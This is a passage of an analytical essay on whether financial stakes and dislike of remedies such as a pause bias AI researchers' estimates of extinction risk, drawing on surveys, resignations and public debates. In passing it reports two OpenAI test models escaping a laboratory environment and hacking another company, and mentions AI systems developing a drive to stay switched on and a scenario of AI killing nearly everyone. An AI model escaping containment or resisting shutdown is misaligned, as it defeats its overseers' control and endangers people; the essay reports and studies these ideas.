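It's easy to tell which conclusions would suit an industry toxicologist's employer, but harder to tell which would suit an AI researcher. The same researcher could lose a fortune from a pause and gain a job from a safety grant, and two colleagues may own very different numbers of shares. Nobody appears to have measured these stakes for individual researchers, so the table lists inferences based on how each group earns its living. Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download.

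| Group | Would lose most from | Could gain from |
|---|---|---|
| Company researchers with shares | A pause; heavy liability | More safety research |
| Company leaders | A pause; a slowdown that binds only their own company | Licensing that small rivals can't afford |
| Academic machine-learning researchers | Low limits on computing power; licences for ordinary experiments | Public money for safety research |
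| Makers of open-weight models | Licensing of releases; liability for other people's uses | Limits that hold back larger rivals |
| AI safety researchers | A pause, if they work for an AI company | More safety research; outside evaluation |
| Critics who stress present harms | Remedies that draw attention and money to extinction | Liability; transparency rules |

### Money, freedom and self-image

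Shares are the easiest stake to quantify. Alexander reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. If a long pause halved the value of a holding that size, its owner would lose $1 million. Ordinary safety rules would cost far less. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* cites Alexander's estimate that such rules add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model. A researcher with shares therefore has good reason to dread a pause but little reason to mind most other remedies.

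Experts can have more than money at stake. Amodei writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Someone who sees their work this way may feel that every delay leads to deaths.

Company leaders also have to think about their rivals. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has said that a pause by one company would do little except change who was in front. A slowdown that binds everyone is less harmful to whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when Amodei proposed such a slowdown. Licensing can also favour the largest companies, because much of its cost doesn't depend on a company's size. A licence that requires $15 million of testing and paperwork adds 1.5% to the cost of a $1 billion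 training run but 15% to that of a $100 million one.

Most academics don't train frontier models, so a pause that covered only those models would hardly interrupt their work. A low limit on computing power might interrupt it, and so might a rule that universities need a licence for ordinary experiments. Some academics would object to any such rule as interference with free inquiry, or would rather not think of their field as dangerous.

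Rules about release threaten makers of open-weight models, who can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. A law that held them responsible for whatever strangers did with it could end open-weight release. Some presumably also take pride in keeping AI out of the hands of a few large companies. They would recognise the complaint in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more consolidated.

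Safety researchers gain money and standing when people take the danger of AI seriously, and much of their work would lose its purpose if the danger turned out to be small. They are therefore the group most likely to show solution attraction. But some of them work for AI companies and own shares, so a pause could hurt them as much as their colleagues.

Critics who stress present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, tend to want liability and transparency rules. Butterick (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight copyright cases over generative AI, complains in *Big AI to humanity* that media predictions of an AI catastrophe are stuck in science fiction. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, at Boston University, argue that writers, artists and academics accept weak arguments against AI because it threatens their income and status. They cite the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compared asking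 academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber.

A simple theory of motives does not explain these critics well. A pause would protect many of them from a technology they dislike, so solution attraction should incline them to believe in the extinction risk that would justify one, but many of them dismiss that risk. They may think it competes with their own concerns for public attention, or they may just find the arguments for it poor.

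### Predictions that could fail

If solution aversion strongly influences what AI experts say about the danger, the following should be true:

- Among researchers who know about equally much, those with more to lose from a pause give lower risk estimates. The prediction fails if a researcher with $2 million in shares answers like a similar colleague with none.
- Researchers with a lot to lose give lower estimates after reading about a pause than after reading about more safety research, which few people dislike. If the effect is about as large as in the public, someone who would otherwise say 10% might say 8%. Researchers with nothing to lose, and no other objection to a pause, answer the same either way.
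- Each group reacts to the remedy that threatens it. Makers of open-weight models lower their estimates when they read about licences for releasing models, and academics when they read about limits on computing power. Someone who simply thinks the danger is small gives a low estimate whatever the remedy.
- When a stake disappears, the estimate rises afterwards. If people instead choose their jobs to suit their beliefs, the estimate rises first and the person then leaves.

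The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* is rough evidence against the prediction about exposure. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei, two other founders of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. They have a great deal to lose from a slowdown, yet they signed a warning that AI might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it.

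This check is weak, however. The signatories volunteered, so their views may not be typical of company employees. They asked for tools to slow the whole industry, which would keep any one company from falling behind. They also had fresh evidence of danger. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that two of its test models had escaped from a laboratory environment and hacked another company. Such news could raise estimates at every level of exposure and hide an existing bias.

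### Do companies gain from talk of extinction?

Alexander distinguishes three versions of the accusation that AI companies exaggerate the danger of AI for profit. The first is that the warnings are advertising, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. The second is that the warnings distract people from the harm AI is doing now. The third and most popular is that companies want rules that only they can satisfy.

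AlgorithmWatch argues that warnings about extinction from AI are a distraction. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, which the companies saw as a threat to their profits. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning about extinction and praising the companies' voluntary rules, and some months later she pushed to weaken the Act.

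*We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, October 2026) argues that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. Ball says Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and may now believe it. In Ball's view, this leads the public to assume that the people who make the technology must know best how dangerous it is. Ball therefore objects more to how the industry frames the question than to any particular probability.

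The third accusation is regulatory capture, which the R Street Institute, a think tank, describes as industry steering regulation to its own advantage. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of US airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) in 40 years.

Capture is the most plausible of the three, because licensing can favour large companies. The evidence for distraction is mostly timing, but powerful chatbots had just appeared in early 2023 and would have alarmed sincere people then too. Executives who ignored their own moratorium may have been insincere, but they may also have feared losing to a rival who kept going. AlgorithmWatch observes that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks. If frightening the public were good for business, other dangerous industries would probably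 have tried it.

Alexander argues that experts outside the AI companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of deep learning, though Hinton worked at Google until 2023.

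Equal worry inside and outside the companies is good evidence against a large bias towards alarm among their staff, but it doesn't show that working there has no effect. Suppose AI companies attract people who would otherwise put the risk at 12% on average, but whose shares and loyalties lower their estimate to 10%. If academics also say 10%, the two groups' estimates match even though one group is biased.

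The evidence that company leaders worried about AI before they had companies goes back to October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology. That month he joined Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in a 62-page debate about strategy. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke of the risk of an arms race and hoped that AI developers could be made to cooperate. Profits from Anthropic can't have caused a fear he had years before he helped found it, but they could still affect which remedies he recommends now. Anyone who has given the same warning for 13 years also has a reputation to protect, so his early statements are weaker evidence against identity-protective reasoning than against a financial motive.

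Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's September proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was reining in its own work. Anthropic later decided to delay a training run by six weeks, which partly weakens this criticism, although the delay is a small sacrifice.

The theory that money explains executives' opinions about AI risk is testable only if it specifies in advance which remedies would help which company. Otherwise it could explain any opinion an executive might hold. Yann LeCun, the third godfather of AI, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. A cynic could argue that he plays the danger down to protect his company, while Amodei plays it up to enrich Anthropic.

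### What a resignation proves

Alexander also points to people who gave up money to speak. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had worked there for four months, and that employees must stay for six months before their shares are theirs to keep. Coxon told Mills that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Mills adds that others who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably kept their shares.

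Coxon's decision to leave two months early is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. So his resignation didn't expose a hidden failure, and outsiders can assess most of his argument.

Resignations are also a biased sample of opinion. For example, 2,000 company researchers might put the chance of catastrophe at 5% on average, while 20 of them put it above 50%. Those 20 would be the most likely to resign in protest. If they all did, the public would hear 20 alarming warnings from sincere, well-informed people and nothing from the hundreds who thought the risk was small and stayed.

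Sincere people can still engage in motivated reasoning. A person who resigns may lose money but gain attention and the admiration of people whose opinion matters to them. Resignations are therefore evidence against the claim that the warnings are lies told for profit, but not against the claim of solution attraction.

Some people share the worry but stay at their labs. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. According to Ball, Hubinger puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. This is a high estimate from someone whose employer would suffer from a pause, but more safety funding would pay for the kind of work he does, so his estimate fits either theory.

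### The sceptics' motives and their reasons

Supporters of regulation accuse opponents of dismissing the danger because they don't want rules. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 tweets and sorted the posts of dozens of accounts into nine lines of attack on AI safety advocates, including that they belong to a "doomer cult" and that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine became more frequent right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the accounts had ties to the AI industry, the White House or political groups that oppose regulation, and Johnston concludes that the advice to "follow the money" applies to the attackers too.

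Johnston looked for accounts that were spreading these attacks, so his analysis can't show how many sceptics have such ties. He found no such ties for some of the most active accounts. Political campaigners are also a poor guide to the AI researchers who answer surveys, because a campaigner can oppose a law without caring whether the danger is real.

The sceptics also give reasons unrelated to regulation. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that AI has real dangers but calls most of the extinction scenarios "preposterous" (Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*). He argues that they treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

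In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that the AI models best at one task tend to be best at others too, that each generation has beaten the last, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. Progress so far supports Alexander, since Pinker doubted in 2022 and 2023 that the models would improve as much as they did. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to answer, because a machine can't work out by thought alone exactly how a new virus will spread. But the need for experiments is a better reason to think AI would take longer to become dangerous than to think it never could.

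Two months later, in a longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026) quotes with approval in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. The complaint is reasonable, since no agreed method produces these numbers, but it applies equally to an estimate of 0.1%.

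Robbins also observes that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. If so, dislike of regulation can hardly explain why the two disagree so sharply about the risk of extinction.

Other sceptics point out that the world rarely changes suddenly. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs unusually strong evidence, and that AI may improve more slowly and unevenly than its most excited observers expect. Williams admits that none of these arguments is decisive. He recalls that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025.

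None of these arguments is wrong just because the person making it would dislike a pause. Judging a claim by where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Kumar and colleagues accuse critics of AI of motivated reasoning, but spend most of their essay answering the critics' arguments. They add that people with a stake in an institution often know more about it, so an interest can improve judgement as well as distort it.

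Motives matter more when there is no argument to check. If a shareholder says that a safety test had a design flaw, other researchers can examine the design. But when the shareholder says only that the risk is 1%, listeners have to decide how far to trust the speaker, so the shares become relevant. Survey answers nearly always give opinions like this, without supporting arguments.

### How many experts have something to lose

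The third premise, that the remedies threaten the interests or identity of many AI experts, is true of some remedies and some experts. A pause would do considerable harm to the interests of company researchers and leaders, and strict rules on release could put makers of open-weight models out of business. But more safety research threatens hardly anyone, and most outside testing would be only a small burden. Some experts also stand to gain from a remedy, which would push their estimates of the risk up.

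The premise is weakest for academics, who made up most of the 2024 sample that Alexander cites, because few of them would lose much money under any of the main remedies. More of them could see the remedies as a threat to their identity, since a professor who owns no shares may still hate to see governments treat machine learning like weapons research. Nobody has measured how many feel this way.

The number of experts with a stake matters because respondents without one dilute the bias in a survey average. Suppose a quarter of respondents have a serious stake, and their dislike of a pause lowers their answers from 10% to 8%. The mean falls by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 percentage points. If another tenth are attracted to a remedy and answer 12% instead of 10%, the mean rises by 0.2 points. The published mean is then 9.7%, compared with 10% if the experts were unbiased.

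## What surveys of AI researchers show about risk and remedies

A distortion of 0.3 percentage points would not be visible in a published mean, so the fourth premise is easier to test by comparing respondents with one another. If solution aversion affects experts, those who most dislike a remedy should give the lowest risk estimates. Testing this requires a survey that asks the same people about both the risk and the remedy. AI Impacts' 2023 survey comes close, because its questionnaire covered the danger of AI, the pace of progress and the priority of safety research.

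*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of the results, published two years after the survey. About 1,600 of the team's 20,066 email addresses didn't work, so the 2,778 respondents are 15% of the 18,459 people they could reach. The team offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes.

Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. When asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of that group gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

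### The questions about remedies

One question was what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". In total, about 35% preferred slower progress and 39% faster. Respondents were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removes the worry that a rival would pull ahead.

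This is only a rough measure of how people feel about a pause, because the question didn't specify who would slow AI down or how. A researcher might be relieved if progress happened to slow and still hate the idea of a government ordering it.

A second question was how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. In 2023, 70% of the 1,329 people who answered said "more" or "much more", up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022.

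Some respondents also read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a very capable AI would follow its instructions to the letter, even where those differ from what people meant. Of these respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, which suggests that researchers can accept that a problem is important without wanting to do more about it.

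### What the wording does to the answers

Each respondent gave two risk estimates. They all divided 100% among five possible outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, of machines that surpass people at every task. Near the end of the survey, each also got one of the three versions of the extinction question. The table shows the results for 2023.

| Question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
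|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the first, "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming machines surpass people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The second version should never get a higher answer than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Yet the second version's median was twice as high. The medians exaggerate the difference because many people answer with round numbers such as 5% and 10%. For the second version, 51% of people answered at least 10%, so the median had to be at least 10%. For the first, 47% did, so the median dropped to the next popular answer. This 4-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 9 points,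 so it may be due to chance.

The answers to the last question in the table are more puzzling because they were lower than those for extinction. They should have been higher, since an extremely bad outcome needn't be extinction and respondents could assume that very powerful machines would exist. Dividing 100% among five outcomes may have reminded people of the good ones, or left less to give to the worst.

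These differences are at least as large as the probable effect of solution aversion. If dislike of a pause lowered a researcher's belief from 10% to 8%, the researcher might still write 10%, which would hide the change, or write 5%, which would make the drop look more than twice as large as it was.

Rounding also affects how to read the successor survey, which AI Impacts ran in 2024 and published in September 2026. More than half of its 1,580 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, so the median was at least 10%. About 47% had already given at least 10% in 2023, across the three versions of the question, so a rise of three or four points in that share would have been enough to make the median appear to double. Alexander also reports that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority, almost the same as before.

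The 2024 response rate was probably lower. AI Impacts mentions tens of thousands of people who didn't take part that year, which would put the rate below about 8%.

### Who answered and who refused

The 2023 survey could easily give a false picture of the field, since 85% of the people invited did not answer. To check how respondents differed from non-respondents, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average, although seniority made little difference to risk estimates. People in Asia were 84% as likely to take part. Since respondents who had studied in Asia tended to give higher extinction estimates, AI Impacts points out that underrepresenting them would make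 the published figures too low.

The shortage of industry researchers among survey respondents is a bigger problem for studying solution aversion than for estimating the field's average opinion, because researchers who own shares in AI companies have the most to lose from a pause.

Few people quit the survey because of the questions. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. Even if all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share who put it at 5% or more would have fallen only from 58% to about 49%.

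Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median extinction estimate of 5%. This is AI Impacts' best evidence that worried people didn't produce the headline figure, since someone who has barely considered the danger is unlikely to have joined the survey to warn people about it.

Grace and colleagues describe a 2019 survey by Zhang and others, who wrote to 2,652 researchers from two of the same conferences and got answers from 524 (20%). Respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. A modest difference in opinion could produce this gap because of rounding, but the gap does suggest that the 5% depends somewhat on who runs the survey and who replies.

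Dislike of a remedy can also affect a survey's results without changing anyone's beliefs, by leading some people not to take part. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link for explaining why, and twelve used it. Two said that, among other reasons, they wanted to keep the research from leading to advocacy for slowing AI and to long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". If people who oppose a slowdown tend to decline, and would also tend to give low estimates of risk, the published estimates will be too high. Solution aversion among those who do answer would lower the estimates, so the two effects could partly cancel out.

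AI Impacts says this tiny poll suggests that about 10% of non-respondents might refuse because of their opinions, but considers so high a share unlikely. That would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If they would all have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who took part, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the published extinction answers. AI Impacts reports that this percentile is also 5%, so refusals on that scale would not change the median. But twelve people are too few to establish how common such refusals are, since two out of twelve is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 2% to 48%.

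### The critics and Grace's reply

Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take the 2023 survey, objected to its questions as well as its tone. He told Scientific American that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully, and the survey didn't ask them to justify their figures.

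The objection to the assumption is fair for the question about extremely bad outcomes. But the extinction questions don't include that assumption and drew higher answers, so it can't explain the alarming results. Dietterich's point about careful analysis is harder to answer, because respondents gave dozens of forecasts in a quarter of an hour, which left little time to check first impressions against the evidence.

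Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without saying how that would happen, and that such vague ideas are a "smokescreen" hiding more urgent problems. One version of the question names a cause, human inability to control advanced AI, and respondents' estimates were no lower for that version. But it still leaves out the steps by which AI would escape control and kill people, so van Erven's first complaint still largely applies. His worry about a smokescreen concerns what the public will do with the answers, so a researcher could share it and still think the risk is high.

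Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of conferences, which left out the leading ones on AI and ethics. Researchers who attend the ethics conferences might well have given lower estimates of extinction risk, if they resemble the critics who stress present harms.

Other critics pointed to the survey's funders, several of which have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that considers AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. In effect, they accused the organisers of solution attraction. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to extinction from AI, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. She also said the world should have "at least one survey" on whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Elsewhere, Grace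 has said that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please its funders.

That reply addresses the concern about money better than the concern that sincere conviction could unintentionally affect the choice of questions. The survey's design is a better defence. The team registered its analysis in advance and has kept its questions almost identical since 2016. It also asked half of the respondents about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before mentioning extinction, even as an example.

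### An open question gets different answers

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, deliberately did not ask for probabilities. They argue that AI Impacts' approach treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides the researchers' uncertainty. In June and July 2024 the team, based at University College London (UCL), invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers, without offering payment. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the final analysis are 4.3% of those invited.

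Of those surveyed, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?". The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4%. Adding the categories for alignment and control, advanced AI and disempowerment brings that to at most about 10%.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology. This is compatible with a median extinction estimate of 5%. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction probably also thinks that misinformation is already happening, and may reasonably name that as the greater worry. The AI Impacts survey, in which researchers rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve, produced the same ranking. Spreading false information came first, with 86% saying it deserves substantial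 or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh.

The open question is useful for studying solution aversion because it doesn't suggest a danger or a remedy. But an answer about misinformation doesn't show whether the respondent puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% or 20%.

The UCL survey also asked about some remedies. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts, an idea close to liability. More than 65% wanted limits on the text and images that companies can use to train models. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, who were more optimistic about AI than the public but also wanted more regulation, as the public did. So many experts favour rules that would restrict their own field, at least in general terms.

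One UCL finding seems to contradict solution aversion. In the survey, 51% of respondents thought that artificial general intelligence, which the survey left undefined, is inevitable. They were more likely than those who doubted this to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%). Under solution aversion, we would expect people who want fast development to worry less.

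But the same people may not hold both views. Suppose that of 100 people who think general intelligence is inevitable, 60 want it as soon as possible and 5 worry most about existential risk. All 5 could be among the 40 who don't want to hurry. Settling this would require comparing the worries of people who want speed with those of people who don't, among respondents who agree about whether general intelligence is coming. The team compared worries by gender, employer, optimism, belief in general intelligence and opinion of the public's knowledge, but not by preferred speed.

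*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The experts estimated risks under a business-as-usual scenario, so their guesses about future remedies should have had less influence. They judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. But a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so these figures are weak evidence about the risk of extinction. The experts assigned most responsibility for dealing with the risks to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Those who blame governments for inaction may be attracted to regulation, but they may also just think that governments have the power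 to act.

### Comparing industry with academia

In AI Impacts' survey, the median chance given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% among both industry researchers and academics. If a stake in AI lowers people's estimates of its risk, the industry figure should be lower. Industry researchers did give a higher median chance to an extremely good outcome, about 13% compared with 10% among academics.

These figures count against a large effect of working in industry. They could easily miss a small one, since a median of 5% wouldn't change if some industry researchers lowered their answers from 10% to 8%. "Industry" also includes many people who don't work on frontier models and own no shares that a pause would affect. Selection could also hide an effect if companies attracted people who were more worried to begin with.

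The UCL survey found that researchers in companies were more likely than other researchers to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to worry about hype (7% compared with 4%) and about jobs (9% compared with 7%). The first result is consistent with solution aversion, but people may also join companies because they already think the public's fears are exaggerated.

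The two groups hardly differed on training data. Among academics, 47% said that companies should need explicit permission from the creators of text and images, and 43% of industry researchers agreed. Many industry researchers therefore seem willing to support a rule that could be very expensive for their employers, even though one would expect self-interest to show on such a remedy.

Professional pride may also influence how experts judge AI risk. When AI Impacts asked 671 experts how far other people's concerns about AI come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Experts who regard worried people as ignorant might resist joining them, which would be identity-protective reasoning. But the experts may be right, since many public worries are mistaken.

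### Why so many support safety research

Around 70% of researchers want more safety research, but fewer than half put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. An unbiased group could produce both results, because a remedy that requires little sacrifice is worthwhile at a much lower level of risk than one that requires a lot.

Suppose more safety research would remove a tenth of the risk and is worth doing if it reduces the risk by at least 0.05 percentage points. Anyone who puts the risk at 0.5% or more should then support it. The pause in the earlier example would remove four-fifths of the risk but had to reduce it by at least 5 percentage points to be worthwhile, so only someone who puts the risk at 6.25% or more should support it. A researcher who honestly puts the risk at 2% would therefore favour more research and oppose the pause.

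The survey's definition of safety research is also very broad. It covers any AI research that aims mainly to minimise the potential risks of AI systems, so someone who worries only about deepfakes or discrimination can support it. For half of the 2023 respondents, the team added an example about bias in AI, and the answers didn't change. Researchers may also support safety research because it would bring money and jobs to their field.

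The support for more safety research does show that most researchers don't dismiss AI risk altogether. It also limits how strong the link between favoring this remedy and giving high estimates of risk can be. If 70% want more safety research and 53% put the risk of extinction below 10%, at least 23% must hold both views, because the two groups add up to 123%. Random subsets of respondents got the safety question, so the percentages should apply to the whole sample.

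Support for such a popular remedy can't tell us whether dislike of harsher ones lowers anyone's estimate.

### Linking each person's answers

The pace question is more useful for that purpose, because researchers disagree about it. The published totals alone show that some researchers who see a large risk don't prefer slower progress. About 65% of respondents didn't prefer slower progress and 47% put the extinction risk at 10% or more, so at least 12% gave both answers.

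Measuring the relation properly requires comparing each respondent's answers on pace and risk. Grace and colleagues report these answers separately in the body of their paper, but they have put the anonymised data online, so other researchers can link each person's answers. Everyone who answered the pace question should also have given at least one risk estimate.

Suppose the data showed that 60% of researchers who want slower progress put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 35% of those who want faster progress. The fourth premise requires a pattern like this, but reverse causation would also produce it. Finding no relation would be more informative. Solution aversion and reverse causation should both push the answers in the same direction, so that result would be hard to reconcile with strong solution aversion.

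Comparing years has the same weakness. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023 only 35% had preferred slower progress, although the two surveys used different questions and sampled different people. If risk estimates have also risen since then, growing acceptance of a slowdown may have made researchers more willing to admit the danger, or three years of rapid progress may have increased both their fear and their support for slowing down.

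The 2023 data may contain a rough, unplanned experiment. AI Impacts assigned many questions at random, and only about half of the respondents got the one on safety research. The extinction question came at the end, so the respondents who got the safety question had presumably just considered a remedy that most of them like. If that assignment was purely random, any systematic difference between the two halves' extinction estimates would come from the different questions they saw.

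With about 1,320 people in each half, this comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 or 6 points in the share who give at least 10%. It could detect a shift of 8 points, the top of the plausible range for the public, but would probably miss one of 2 to 4 points. It would also test attraction to a popular remedy rather than aversion to an unpopular one. The other half may have seen questions, such as those about Russell's argument, that affected their estimates in other ways.

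The main gap in the survey evidence is that neither AI Impacts nor the UCL team randomly assigned respondents to read about an unwelcome remedy, such as a pause, before asking how dangerous AI is.

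## Other explanations of why AI experts disagree

Until someone runs that experiment, the case for solution aversion depends partly on how much disagreement the other explanations leave unexplained. Experts may know different things about AI safety, start from different assumptions about how the world changes, or have chosen jobs that suited their existing beliefs. None of these explanations requires anyone to dislike a remedy, but dislike could still contribute to these differences, for instance if people avoid reading arguments for a conclusion they dread.

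### Knowing the safety literature

Many people who build AI have never studied the arguments that it is dangerous. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. Nearly all of them knew the standard methods of machine learning. But 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Similarly, 58% had at most heard the name of "scalable oversight", the supervision of AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

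People who knew these terms were more concerned about AI. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field found two broad groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, expected it to have no goals of its own, and thought others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The other saw AI as an agent that people can't control and that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Those who saw AI as a tool knew less of the safety literature, and Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the arguments rather than from rejecting them.

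The link is weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23. Squaring this shows that one answer can account for about 5% of the variation in the other.

A handful of safety researchers may also have produced much of the pattern. Their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them, and most came from the fellowship that funded the survey. Their average on the off-switch question was so low that none of them can have agreed. About 20 to 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well. If all seven safety researchers were in that group, excluding them raises the share who agreed from 15% to between 21% and 23%. The remaining gap is 18 to 20 points, with a margin of error of more than 20 points, so the survey doesn't show that knowledge is correlated with concern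 among ordinary machine-learning researchers.

If ignorance of the arguments causes scepticism, reading them should make people less sceptical. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings raised it little more than the magazine article did. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

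Attendees at the Harvard event heard more than an hour of argument, including objections to the speaker's case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that nine of the 15 people who had previously heard little about the subject raised their risk estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This suggests that arguments can change newcomers' minds, although people who choose to attend such a talk may be easier to persuade than others. Before the event, people who knew more about the subject did not give noticeably higher estimates, which is some evidence against the knowledge explanation.

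### Avoiding unwelcome arguments

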